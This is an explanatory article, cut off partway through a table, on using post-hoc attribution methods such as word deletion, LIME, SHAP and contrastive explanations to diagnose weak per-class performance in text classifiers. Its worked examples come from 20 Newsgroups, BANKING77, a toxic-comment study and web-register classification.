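# Using post-hoc explanations to diagnose why a text classifier performs well on some categories and poorly on others

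## Per-class scores and what an explanation can add to them

Text classification is the automatic sorting of texts into a fixed set of categories, as in filtering spam, routing customer messages to the right department or filing news stories by topic. Each category is called a class, and its name is the label. To build a classifier, developers usually collect texts that people have labelled and train it with an algorithm that adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. Performance often varies between classes. A classifier can be nearly perfect on one class and miss half the texts of another while its average score still looks respectable.

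A table of counts is enough to show that a class is weak, but the cause is harder to find because a modern classifier has millions of parameters that nobody can interpret directly. Researchers therefore use post-hoc explanations, which describe a trained model's behaviour without changing the model. For text classifiers, these explanations mostly show how far each word pushed the model towards the class it picked. The words behind a weak class's errors sometimes point to a fault in the data or in the classes.

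### One score per class

A multi-class classifier takes in a text and puts out one number for each class. The class with the highest number is the prediction. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use logistic regression to show where the numbers come from. Every feature of the text (a word, say, or a punctuation mark) has a separate weight for each class. For class *k* the classifier adds up the weights of the features it finds, adds a constant, and gets a raw score *z<sub>k</sub>*, which the field calls a logit. A function named softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one:

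$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Neural networks compute the raw scores in a far more complicated way, but most multi-class networks end with the same step. In multi-label classification, a text can have several labels or none, and developers usually treat each class as a separate yes-or-no problem (Ross, 2025).

When a classifier has separate weights for each class, a feature's weight for one class has to be compared with its weights for the others. In the textbook's example, a three-way sentiment classifier gives the exclamation mark a weight of 3.5 for positive, 3.1 for negative and −5.3 for neutral. The exclamation mark therefore mainly counts against neutral and barely separates positive from negative, but anyone who looked only at the 3.5 would take it for a sign of praise.

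### Three hundred customer messages

Suppose an online shop has a classifier that sorts customer messages into billing, delivery and returns, and tests it on 100 messages from each class. The confusion matrix counts how many messages from each true class the classifier assigns to each predicted class.

| True class | Predicted billing | Predicted delivery | Predicted returns | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
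| Billing | 92 | 5 | 3 | 100 |
| Delivery | 4 | 88 | 8 | 100 |
| Returns | 10 | 35 | 55 | 100 |
| All | 106 | 128 | 66 | 300 |

A class's support is the number of examples it has in the data being counted. The classifier gets 92 + 88 + 55 = 235 messages right, an accuracy of 0.78.

Recall is the share of a class's texts that the classifier finds, so for returns it is 55 out of 100. Precision is the share of the texts assigned to a class that belong there. The classifier labeled 66 messages as returns and 55 of them were, so its precision is 0.83. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and it is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average would be.

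| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Delivery | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Returns | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The classifier does worse on returns and delivery than on billing, but in opposite ways. It applies the returns label too rarely, though it is mostly right when it does, and it applies the delivery label too often. Both scores are low largely because of the same 35 returns messages, which it labels as delivery. Correcting only those predictions would raise F1 to 0.90 for returns and 0.91 for delivery, so the two low scores may share a single cause.

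Two common averages summarise the table in one number. A macro average computes the measure for each class and takes the mean, which gives an F1 of 0.78 here. A micro average pools the counts of all classes before computing the measure. Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 all equal accuracy when every text has exactly one true and one predicted class, so the micro F1 here is also 0.78. Neither figure reveals the 0.66. Opitz also warns that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different formulas, the one above and the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. The second formula gives 0.79 for the shop, but the two results can differ by as much as 0.5.

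Unequal class sizes make micro and macro averages diverge. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a three-class example with 100 observations in which micro F1 is 80% but one class has a recall of only 50%. Macro recall is lower, at 74.4%, which suggests a problem but doesn't identify the class responsible. In Jurafsky and Martin's extreme example, 100 of a million tweets are about a certain brand of pie. A classifier that never predicts "about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of them.

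A low F1 on a rare class partly reflects the make-up of the test set, which complicates comparisons between classes. If the shop's test set had contained only 20 returns messages, and the classifier had labelled them in the same proportions as before (11 as returns, 7 as delivery, 2 as billing), accuracy would rise to 0.87 and delivery's F1 to 0.88. Recall for returns would still be 0.55, but its F1 would fall to 0.52, because the 11 billing and delivery messages mislabelled as returns would now make up half of all the messages the classifier gave that label. It is therefore worth checking precision, recall and support separately before looking for a cause inside the model.

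### What the counts leave open

The confusion matrix shows which classes the misclassified returns messages were assigned to. The classifier labelled 35 returns messages as delivery, but only 8 delivery messages as returns. The matrix cannot show why, because several different causes would produce the same 35 errors. Customers who want to send something back may tend to mention the parcel it came in. The shop may never have decided which class a message about a failed pick-up belongs to, or an annotator may have mislabelled delivery complaints as returns.

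The obvious next step is to read the 35 messages. Doknic, Möller and Kralj (2025), in *MLMC*, interviewed two researchers who build classifiers, one for scientific papers and one for bird sounds. Both wanted to see individual items and judge for themselves whether the predictions made sense. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) turns such reading into a fixed procedure for language models that classify from written definitions. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) instead uses a language model to do the reading. The model receives notes on texts of class A that a classifier mistook for class B, and must turn these into a rule for telling A from B. Each direction of confusion is handled separately.

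Even a careful reading of the messages shows only which words they contain. A person or a language model can always come up with a plausible story about which words misled the classifier, but checking whether the classifier used those words requires changing its input and observing the output.

### Deleting a word

The simplest thing to do is to delete a word and run the classifier again. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied this to neural text models. The change in a class's score is the word's attribution for that class: a number for how much the word raised or lowered the score. For a word *w* in a text *x*,

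$$a_k(w) = z_k(x) - z_k(x \text{ without } w)$$

Take one of the shop's 35: "Parcel arrived today, shoes too small, please collect them." The true class is returns. Let the raw scores be 2.4 for delivery, 1.9 for returns and −0.5 for billing, so that delivery wins by 0.5. (The numbers, like the shop, are made up.) Deleting four of the words, one at a time, gives this:

| Deleted word | Delivery score left | Returns score left | Attribution for delivery | Attribution for returns | Attribution for delivery over returns |
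|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parcel | 1.0 | 1.2 | +1.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| arrived | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| small | 2.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −1.2 |
| collect | 1.8 | 1.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

"Parcel" has the highest attribution for delivery, but it also supports returns, since many people who send things back mention a parcel. The last column subtracts each word's returns attribution from its delivery attribution. By that measure, "arrived" contributed most to the mistake. The column is a contrastive explanation, which explains why the model chose one class over another specific class. It is nearly always the column to look at for a misclassified text, because the error consists in one class scoring higher than another.

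An attribution can change sign depending on whether it explains a raw score or a probability. Deleting "parcel" lowers the raw returns score from 1.9 to 1.2, which makes the word look like evidence for returns. Yet with billing unchanged, the probability of returns rises from 0.37 to 0.50, because the delivery score falls by more. Softmax divides by the sum over all classes, so an attribution for a probability already compares each class with the rest. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) makes the same point about image classifiers, where explaining the softmax output gives a contrastive answer and explaining the logit does not. Two people can delete the same word from the same message and correctly report opposite signs, so an attribution means little unless it is reported with the name of the score it explains.

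BANKING77 is a public collection of 13,083 banking customer-service queries under 77 labels, some of which partly overlap, according to the paper that introduced it, *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020). *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) compared the top-ranked words of the BANKING77 classes and found that most of a trained classifier's errors fell between classes whose top words were largely the same. The paper also gives an example of two voice-assistant labels, set_alarm and query_alarm. Attributions for set_alarm highlight "set" and "alarm", while the word that identifies a query_alarm request is "check". The attributions came from a large language model and the errors from a smaller model trained separately, which suggests that the problem lies more in the texts and labels than in the quirks of a single model.

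Li and colleagues also noted that deletion could be used for error analysis. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-probability of the *correct* label when the word was deleted, and some scores were negative, meaning that the model did better without those words. In film reviews, the word with the most negative score was "revelatory", from a negative review that called the film "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Words like "bonehead", from a rave review of the summer's smartest bonehead comedy, scored nearly as low. The list is a fair guide to what the model could not handle: concessions, irony, and sentiment words that describe the plot.

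Deletion is a crude method because it leaves broken sentences that may be unlike anything in the training data. If a message contains both "parcel" and "package", removing either may change little, so both will look unimportant even though the model relies on the pair. Other methods, such as LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients, address some of these problems. But with any of these methods, an attribution describes only one trained model, so a strong attribution doesn't prove that the task needs the feature. When Li and colleagues studied the numbers that represent each word inside a network, they found that a single number dominated in nearly every task. After they removed it and retrained the network, another became dominant, and accuracy held up when they removed that one too.

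Explanations sometimes don't show why a model failed. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) sorted the failures of large language models by whether attribution made them intelligible. Some could be understood from the input words, and others only after the researchers traced the model's internal steps. A substantial fraction of the failures on mathematics problems remained unexplained by either method.

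### One prediction and a whole class

The parcel example concerns one prediction, but per-class F1 depends on a hundred of them, so a single message cannot account for it. A class explanation summarises the words that drive a model's predictions of one class across many texts. The simplest method is averaging, which Li and colleagues did for single words by taking the mean attribution over all test texts that contain the word. The choice of messages to average matters greatly for the shop. Averaging over all 128 messages with the predicted label delivery would show which words the model associates with delivery, and "parcel" and "arrived" would surely top the list, reasonably enough. Averaging over only the 35 returns messages among them, and explaining the margin of delivery over returns, would bear much more directly on the fault. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) formalises this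 approach by attributing the difference between two classes' raw scores, then averaging over a chosen group, such as the confused examples, to profile the boundary between the classes.

Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets*, traced a classifier's errors on BANKING77 from a confusion table to a suspected cause. The most frequent confusion was mistaking getting_spare_card for top_up_by_card_charge. In each of these errors, the word "card" linked the message to both labels. They then compared the messages *predicted* to be top_up_by_card_charge with those that truly were. "Card" was more common in the predicted group, and "top" and "up" were less common. They concluded that the model associated "card" too strongly with that label. Any developer can make the same comparison. However, the confusion occurred only three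 times in 3,080 test messages, and they did not change the word to see whether the errors disappeared.

Explaining what a model predicts is also different from explaining where it fails. Walraven, Adhikari and Veenman (2022) show this in *PERFEX* with a toy dataset of red and blue points, each with coordinates *x* and *y*. Their classifier uses only *x*, predicting red below 20 and blue otherwise. They then flipped the labels of some points with a high *y*. Accuracy is perfect where *y* is at most 10.96 and 0.72 above that. An attribution for any prediction would name only *x*, even though the errors occur only at high *y*. Similarly, text attributions can miss the source of errors. If returns messages from one warehouse have bad labels, the attributions for those messages may still look sensible.

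### Five candidate causes

A classifier can perform poorly on a class because its training data contained too few examples of it. If the shop trained on 3,000 delivery messages and 60 about returns, the classifier may have learned to link "refund" to returns without ever being trained on a message that says "doesn't fit". To check for this, the shop needs the class's support in the training data, because its test set has 100 messages per class regardless of how many were used in training.

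A spurious cue is a feature that predicts a class in the data but isn't part of what the class means. Suppose the shop collected its returns messages in January, when half of them mention a gift. A classifier that relies on "gift" will do well on January's messages but badly on June's. Battogtokh and colleagues found another case in CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant under 150 labels, where the most frequent confusion was between vaccines and cancel_reservation. The errors all contained the word "cuba". Many of the training and test messages about cancelling named a country (Spain, Mexico, Zimbabwe), although none needed a particular one to make sense, and the model had apparently learned to treat country names as a sign of cancelled bookings.

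An annotation artefact is a regularity that annotators leave in the data by the way they write, select or label the texts. If the shop has too few real returns messages, its staff might invent some and begin nearly all of them with "I would like to return", which real customers don't do. Artefacts can also make a class look strong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a plain logistic regression to find the step marked as the error in 311 step-by-step records of failed runs. The model found all 311 from the wording of the steps, but only 21.2% without access to the reasoning in them. It still found 306 after stock phrases such as "repetitive loop" were deleted and it was retrained. A perfect score of this kind is little evidence of skill at diagnosing failures, whether the pattern came from annotators or from how the records were made.

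Label overlap occurs when the definitions of two classes both fit the same text. "The courier never picked up my return" is about both delivery and returns, and more training cannot determine which label is correct. *The Role of Orthographic Consistency in Multilingual Embedding Models for Text Classification* (2025) reports 30 Kurdish texts from the class Culture that a model classified as Politics. Most discussed government policy on language or religion, so Politics was arguably a reasonable label for them.

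A label error is a recorded label that the class definitions do not support, such as "returns" for the message "Where is my parcel?" In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) found a customer's question "how many days processing new card?" labelled contactless_not_working. Two automatic filters flagged over 1,400 of the 10,003 training messages as suspect, and a classifier's F1 rose from 0.878 to 0.920 after Ying and Thomas removed them. This gain somewhat overstates the benefit of cleaning, because they tested each classifier on its own version of the data, and the trimmed version had also lost many of its hardest test items. A flagged label may also be correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, reports that when people checked the candidates a similar filter had picked out of ten well-known datasets,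 51% were mislabelled.

These causes are connected. Spurious cues can come from annotation artefacts, from the season in which a shop collects its messages, or from chance. Chance does more damage in small classes, where five messages from one customer who always signs off with "Cheers" can lead the classifier to treat that word as evidence for the class. Overlap between classes produces what look like label errors, because annotators who must choose one label for a text that fits two will not all choose the same one. Ying and Thomas list two nearly identical questions about how long a new card takes to arrive, one labelled card_arrival and the other card_delivery_estimate. Their filter counts both as suspect, yet neither label is plainly wrong, and correcting such labels one by one would waste effort if the two definitions stayed the same. A class with too few examples needs more of them,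 overlapping classes need redrawn or merged definitions, and label errors need relabelling. To find out which remedy applies, a developer generally has to change one suspected cause and measure again.

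## Newsgroup posts: classes recognised by their message headers

Message headers are a good first example of a cue because a developer can remove them in one step before retraining the classifier. The posts come from 20 Newsgroups, a collection researchers have used to test text classifiers since the 1990s. Newsgroups were the discussion boards of Usenet, a forerunner of today's web forums. The UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) describes a thousand posts from each of twenty groups, on subjects such as motorcycles, hockey, cryptography and religion. Each post is labelled with the name of the group its author sent it to, rather than a topic chosen by someone who read it.

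Besides the author's message, a raw post has header lines that give the sender's address, the subject and often the computer that the post came from. Many posts end with a signature, and replies usually quote earlier posts. Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024), in *Standardness Clouds Meaning*, counted 8,644 sender addresses and found that 3% of the senders had written roughly a third of all the lines. A classifier can therefore label many posts correctly by recognising their senders.

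### Three groups about religion

The groups alt.atheism, soc.religion.christian and talk.religion.misc (atheism, Christianity and miscellaneous religion below) cover closely related topics. *Twenty Newsgroups Classification Example*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning toolkit Apache Mahout, includes the confusion matrix of a classifier for all twenty groups. The training counts below come from *A New Approach for Topic Detection using Adaptive Neural Networks* (2019), which lists the standard split.

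| Class | Training posts | Test posts | Correct | Mistaken for Christianity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 598 | 398 | 372 | – | 0.93 |
| Atheism | 480 | 319 | 152 | 86 | 0.48 |
| Miscellaneous religion | 377 | 251 | 27 | 100 | 0.11 |

Classes with fewer training examples have lower recall, but the difference between 480 and 377 examples is too small to explain the drop from 0.48 to 0.11 on its own. Label overlap is a likelier cause. *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2014) points out that a post sent to one group may suit another equally well, because its author may not have known the other group existed.

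The labels are also poor guides to content. Cech and colleagues read a hundred atheism posts and judged that only 26 were about atheism. One of the others discussed depression and the decline of the nuclear family, and its label made sense only to someone who had followed the whole thread. Conversely, *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019) reprints a post on the meaning of atheism that is labelled sci.med, the group for medicine.

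Newer models have not solved this problem. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) removed headers and footers and tested several models on all twenty classes. A naive Bayes classifier, which does little more than count words, classified 71.2% of posts correctly. A large language model with 27 billion parameters and no training examples scored 71.8%, and one with 397 billion scored 66.4%. The best result, 76.3%, came from a smaller language model trained on the posts. Sada and colleagues partly blame posts sent to several groups at once, but these make up about 4% of the collection according to the UCI KDD Archive, so they can't account for most of the errors.

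### Scores with and without the headers

eli5's *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, a tutorial for a Python library that inspects models, gives per-class scores before and after cleaning. The model is a logistic regression on word counts with four classes. In the second run the tutorial removed headers and footers from both training and test posts but kept the quotations.

| Class | Precision, full posts | Recall, full posts | F1, full posts | Precision, stripped | Recall, stripped | F1, stripped |
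|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Computer graphics | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Christianity | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Accuracy fell from 0.891 to 0.852, mostly because recall for Christianity dropped by twelve points, or nearly 50 posts. Recall for the other three classes hardly changed. Precision for atheism fell by ten points, so the classifier probably labelled many of the missed Christianity posts as atheism.

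The weights of the first model show why. For Christianity, the largest positive weight belonged to "rutgers", the name of a university, ahead of "church" and "christians". The largest negative weights belonged to "host", "nntp" and "posting", which all come from a single header line, NNTP-Posting-Host. This line names the sender's computer and has nothing to do with religion, but the model had learned that a post without it was more likely to be about Christianity. *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, a note by the developers of scikit-learn, the Python library that most people use to load the collection, explains that the line is more frequent in some groups than in others.

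Quotations also contain cues. scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* multiplies each word's weight by its average value in the training posts, which gives a simple class explanation. The top five words for atheism were "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". Keith Allan Schneider posted from Caltech, and each reply to him began with a line giving his name and address, so his name counted as evidence even in other people's posts. After headers, footers and quotations were removed, the top five were "don" (from "don't"), "people", "say", "religion" and "post". These words don't describe atheism well, but they fit what Cech and colleagues found when they read the posts.

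The automatic filters miss some of the metadata as well. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (2014) reports that many signatures got past the filter because they did not have the expected layout. Some of the patterns the method then found in the posts identified single authors perfectly. One of these authors, Gordon Banks, always included the motto "Skepticism is the chastity of the intellect".

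Stripping metadata also removes legitimate evidence, so the fall in scores somewhat overstates the role of spurious cues. The header includes the subject line, which often names the topic. Some replies also contain little besides a quotation. When *ISBC* (2026) removed all three kinds of metadata, it dropped 625 of the 18,846 posts because they had fewer than 20 characters left. scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* separates the effect of stripping the test posts from that of stripping the training posts. A classifier trained on full posts had a macro F1 of only 0.77 on stripped ones, and training it on stripped posts lowered the score further.

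### How LIME explains one post

Anyone can inspect a logistic regression by printing its weights, but most classifiers are harder to inspect. For these, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME works by running the classifier on new texts and doesn't need access to its internals.

To explain how the classifier labels one post, LIME makes several thousand variants of the post by deleting words at random, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words left in each variant, giving more weight to variants with fewer words deleted. The linear model is limited to a handful of words, and their coefficients are the explanation.

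In symbols, *x* is the post, *z* a variant, and *z′* a row of ones and zeros that records which words the variant keeps. The classifier's probability for the chosen class is *f*(*z*), and *g* is the linear model. LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *D* is a distance between texts, and *σ* controls how quickly the weights fall as that distance grows. The term Ω is zero if *g* uses at most *K* words and infinite if it uses more. Trying every set of *K* words would take too long, so LIME chooses the words with lasso, a kind of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients by least squares.

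*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) shows how to read the result. A classifier gave a post a 0.58 probability of belonging to the atheism class, and the word "Posting" had a coefficient of 0.15, so deleting that word should lower the probability to about 0.43. The actual probability may differ because the coefficient comes from a linear approximation of the classifier.

The eli5 tutorial *TextExplainer* uses the library's own version of LIME to explain why a four-class model assigned a post about kidney stones to medicine with a probability of 0.995. Deleting six highlighted words, including "kidney", "stones" and "pain", lowered that probability to 0.376 and made Christianity the most likely class, at 0.414.

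The same tutorial demonstrates a failure of LIME with an artificial classifier that picks medicine if the text contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. LIME found the "medication" rule but missed the one about length. The linear model agreed with this classifier on only 79% of the variants (weighted by closeness), compared with 99% for the original classifier, and the lower figure was a warning. But a good fit doesn't guarantee a reliable explanation. LIME's whole-word explanation of a classifier that works on fragments of words was misleading despite 92% agreement.

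### Atheism against Christianity

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a support vector machine trained to separate atheism posts from Christianity posts. The classifier labelled 94% of the test posts correctly, but for one of them LIME highlighted the header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. If they used the standard training set, the word appeared in about 235 atheism posts, or half the class, and only two or three Christianity posts. When they removed the headers, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters instead.

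To find out how much this mattered, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the suspect words by hand.

| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Posts cleaned by hand | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the web pages. Part of the fall from 94.0% to 57.3% must come from the change of genre, since web pages are written differently from Usenet arguments. Comparing the two classifiers on the same web pages gives better evidence. The classifier that scored lower on the newsgroup test scored nearly twelve percentage points higher on these pages.

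A developer who explains only the low-scoring classes could easily miss a fault like this. In the eli5 table, Christianity has a recall of 0.98 and shares the best F1, so a developer would have little reason to investigate it, yet its recall depended on the headers more than any other class's did. Testing on more posts from the same newsgroups would not have revealed the fault, because they contain the same cue.

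Reading an explanation for every post is out of the question, so Ribeiro and colleagues added a way to choose a few, called SP-LIME (SP for "submodular pick"). It first gives each word *j* an importance based on the size of its coefficients *w<sub>ij</sub>* in the explanations of all posts *i*:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |w_{ij}|}$$

It then picks posts one by one, each time taking the post whose explanation contains the uncovered words with the highest total importance. A second post explained only by "Posting" and "Host" adds nothing, so the procedure skips it. This greedy procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The formula ignores the sign of a coefficient and the class of the post, so the selection represents the model as a whole. To explain a single class, it would make sense to run the procedure only on the posts that the model assigned to that class.

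To test whether people with no training in machine learning could repair the classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw ten posts with ten highlighted words in each, and marked the words they thought had no bearing on the subject. The researchers deleted those words from the data, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to other workers, for three rounds. Ten people took part in the first round, and because each retrained classifier went to several new workers, there were 250 classifiers by the third. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know about them, and it rose more when SP-LIME chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. A full sequence took about eleven minutes of work and removed 200 words on average. Deleting words suits a model that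 counts words. A later method for neural networks, called FIND, switches off learned features instead.

"Posting" was an easy target for the workers because it is plainly not a religious term, but other cues look legitimate. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) ran LIME repeatedly on a post about cryptography and got "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" each time. It calls these words relevant and says they make the model seem very credible. But Sternlight was the surname of a regular poster and Netcom was an internet provider, so they are the same sort of cue as "keith" and "caltech". Researchers have since used planted cues to test whether readers notice them without being told what to look for.

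### Shapley values and SHAP

Header words nearly always come together, so deleting them one at a time can hide their effect, as with "parcel" and "package" in the shop's messages. Shapley values deal with this by considering every combination of words. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. For a text with a set *N* of *n* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is

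$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *f*(*S*) is the model's output when only the words in *S* are present. The formula looks worse than it is. Start from an empty text, add the words in some order, and note how much the output changes when word *i* goes in. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

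Take an invented three-word text, "posting host atheists", and suppose that the probability of atheism is 0.30 for an empty text. Either header word alone raises it to 0.80, and the two together also give 0.80. "Atheists" alone gives 0.40. With "atheists" and at least one header word the probability is 0.90. There are six possible orders:

| Order of entry | Change from "posting" | Change from "host" | Change from "atheists" |
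|---|---|---|---|
| posting, host, atheists | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| posting, atheists, host | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| host, posting, atheists | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| host, atheists, posting | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| atheists, posting, host | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| atheists, host, posting | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The three values add up to 0.60, the difference between the model's scores for the full text (0.90) and the empty text (0.30). Simple deletion would give zero for both header words and a positive attribution only for "atheists", so the model would look sensible.

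The number of combinations doubles with every word, so a text of twenty words has more than a million. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) is a family of methods that avoid testing every combination. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) summarises the main ones. KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients approximate Shapley values. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for models built from decision trees. DeepSHAP passes attributions backwards through a neural network.

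### What the two methods answer

LIME estimates how the output would change if someone altered this text a little. SHAP divides the difference between the output for this text and a baseline output among the words. For the three-word text, if LIME gives weight only to the closest variants, those with a single word missing, its coefficient for "posting" is zero, as with simple deletion. If it weights all eight variants equally, the coefficient is 0.25, the same as the Shapley value. Between these extremes, the coefficient depends on *σ*, which most users leave at its default. Shapley values always add up to the whole difference between the output and the baseline, whereas LIME coefficients need not add up to any particular value. However, that difference depends on the choice of baseline, and an empty post is an odd baseline for a real one.

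Both methods explain one number at a time, so a model with four classes has four explanations for each post, and Ribeiro and colleagues treat every class separately. With two classes, the choice of which to explain hardly matters, because whatever raises the probability of atheism lowers that of Christianity by the same amount. With twenty, it is better to explain the margin between the predicted class and the true one, as for the parcel message. A developer using exact Shapley values can get a correct explanation of the margin by subtracting the values for one class from those for the other. With LIME, subtraction works only if both explanations use the same variants and the same words, and they often don't use the same words because LIME picks its *K* words separately for each class. It is safer to run LIME on the margin directly.

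### Fluent variants in place of broken text

LIME and the usual forms of SHAP for text leave broken sentences, just as simple deletion does. One of eli5's variants of the kidney-stone post begins "As my kidney , isn' any". Broken sentences do little harm to a classifier that only counts words, but they can mislead a neural network that uses word order. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) found this problem with BERT, a widely used neural language model, and proposed removing whole sentences instead of words. The variants then read normally, but the explanation is coarser.

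*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps single words as the unit but uses a large language model to fill the gaps where words are removed. For each variant, the method fixes which words must stay unchanged, and the language model replaces the rest. In half of the variants it must preserve the predicted class, and in the other half it must try to move the text towards another class. Twenty variants are enough, whereas LIME uses thousands. The remaining steps are the same as in LIME, except that the measure of closeness also takes meaning into account.

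They tested LIME-LLM on 150 short texts by comparing its attributions with words that people had marked as the reasons for the label. The score was the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random ranking gets 0.5. On film reviews LIME-LLM scored 0.681, 34% more than LIME. On sentences with grammatical errors it scored 0.598, 135% more than LIME, which implies that LIME scored about 0.25. That is far worse than chance, so much of the gain comes from the weak baseline.

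These results are weaker evidence for diagnosing a weak class than they appear. Mihaila and colleagues used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Agreement with human reasons is also the wrong measure for a spurious cue. Nobody would mark "Posting" as a reason to classify a post as atheist, so a method that correctly exposed the header would score lower. Each coefficient also now depends on what the language model wrote in the gap. Replacing "terrible" with "great" tests something different from deleting it, and will usually give a larger coefficient.

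### Trigger words in toxic comments

A spurious cue made a newsgroup class look strong, and a study of harmful content suggests that cue words can also cause false alarms in a weak class. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa, a neural language model related to BERT, to find toxic reader comments on news sites. Accuracy on 4,000 test comments was 0.94, but F1 for the toxic class was only 0.62. The classifier caught 196 of 316 toxic comments and raised 118 false alarms.

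F1 for the non-toxic class, calculated from the same counts, was 0.97, only slightly better than the 0.96 that a classifier would score if it never flagged anything.

Dhara and Sheth applied SHAP to confident predictions of each kind. In the false alarms, SHAP often attributed the prediction mainly to a single trigger word, such as a swear word or a political term, in a comment that was not toxic as a whole. One example is a sarcastic remark that Hillary Clinton enjoys looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". In the toxic comments that the classifier missed, the attributions were weak and spread over many words, which fits insults made by insinuation. Dhara and Sheth also used integrated gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes step by step from a blank to the full text. It generally spread the attribution more widely than SHAP did, so how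 concentrated an explanation looks depends partly on the method.

Explicit insults also dominated the explanations for toxic comments that the classifier caught. Those explanations look reasonable on their own, since an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. The false alarms suggest that the classifier gives too little weight to the sentence around the insult. Dhara and Sheth chose their examples by hand and do not report how many of the 118 false alarms follow this pattern. They also did not replace the trigger words and rerun the classifier, which would have shown how many of the false alarms disappeared.

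## Types of web page: keyword lists for strong and weak classes

The trigger words in the toxic-comment study came from a few hand-picked comments. A word list computed from thousands of texts is less open to selective reading, but a second classifier trained in the same way on the same data might produce a different list. A Finnish research group measured how much the lists differ by training a web page classifier a hundred times.

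### Eight registers

The pages come from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE). A register is a kind of text defined by the situation it is used in, such as a recipe, an interview or a sermon. CORE's compilers collected nearly 50,000 pages by searching Google for very common three-word sequences, so they did not have to decide in advance which kinds of page to include. Four Mechanical Turk workers then classified each page, and a label needed at least two votes, according to *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues, 2024). Three or more workers agreed on only 69% of the pages. *Beyond the English Web* (Repo, Skantsi and colleagues, 2021) reports that 12% of the pages have more than one label.

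In *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022) used 38,760 of these pages to train and test XLM-R, a multilingual language model related to BERT. They trained it 100 times, each time on a new random two-thirds of the pages, and tested it on the rest. The standard deviation (SD) below measures how much F1 varied across the 100 models.

| Register | Typical pages | Mean F1 | SD | Test pages (mean) |
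|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrical | songs, poems | 82% | 9 | 181 |
| Narrative | news, sports reports, personal blogs | 78% | 2 | 5,780 |
| Interactive discussion | forums, question-and-answer pages | 76% | 3 | 915 |
| Informational description | encyclopedia and research articles | 66% | 1 | 3,352 |
| Opinion | reviews, opinion blogs, sermons, advice | 55% | 5 | 2,803 |
| How-to | instructions, recipes | 54% | 6 | 539 |
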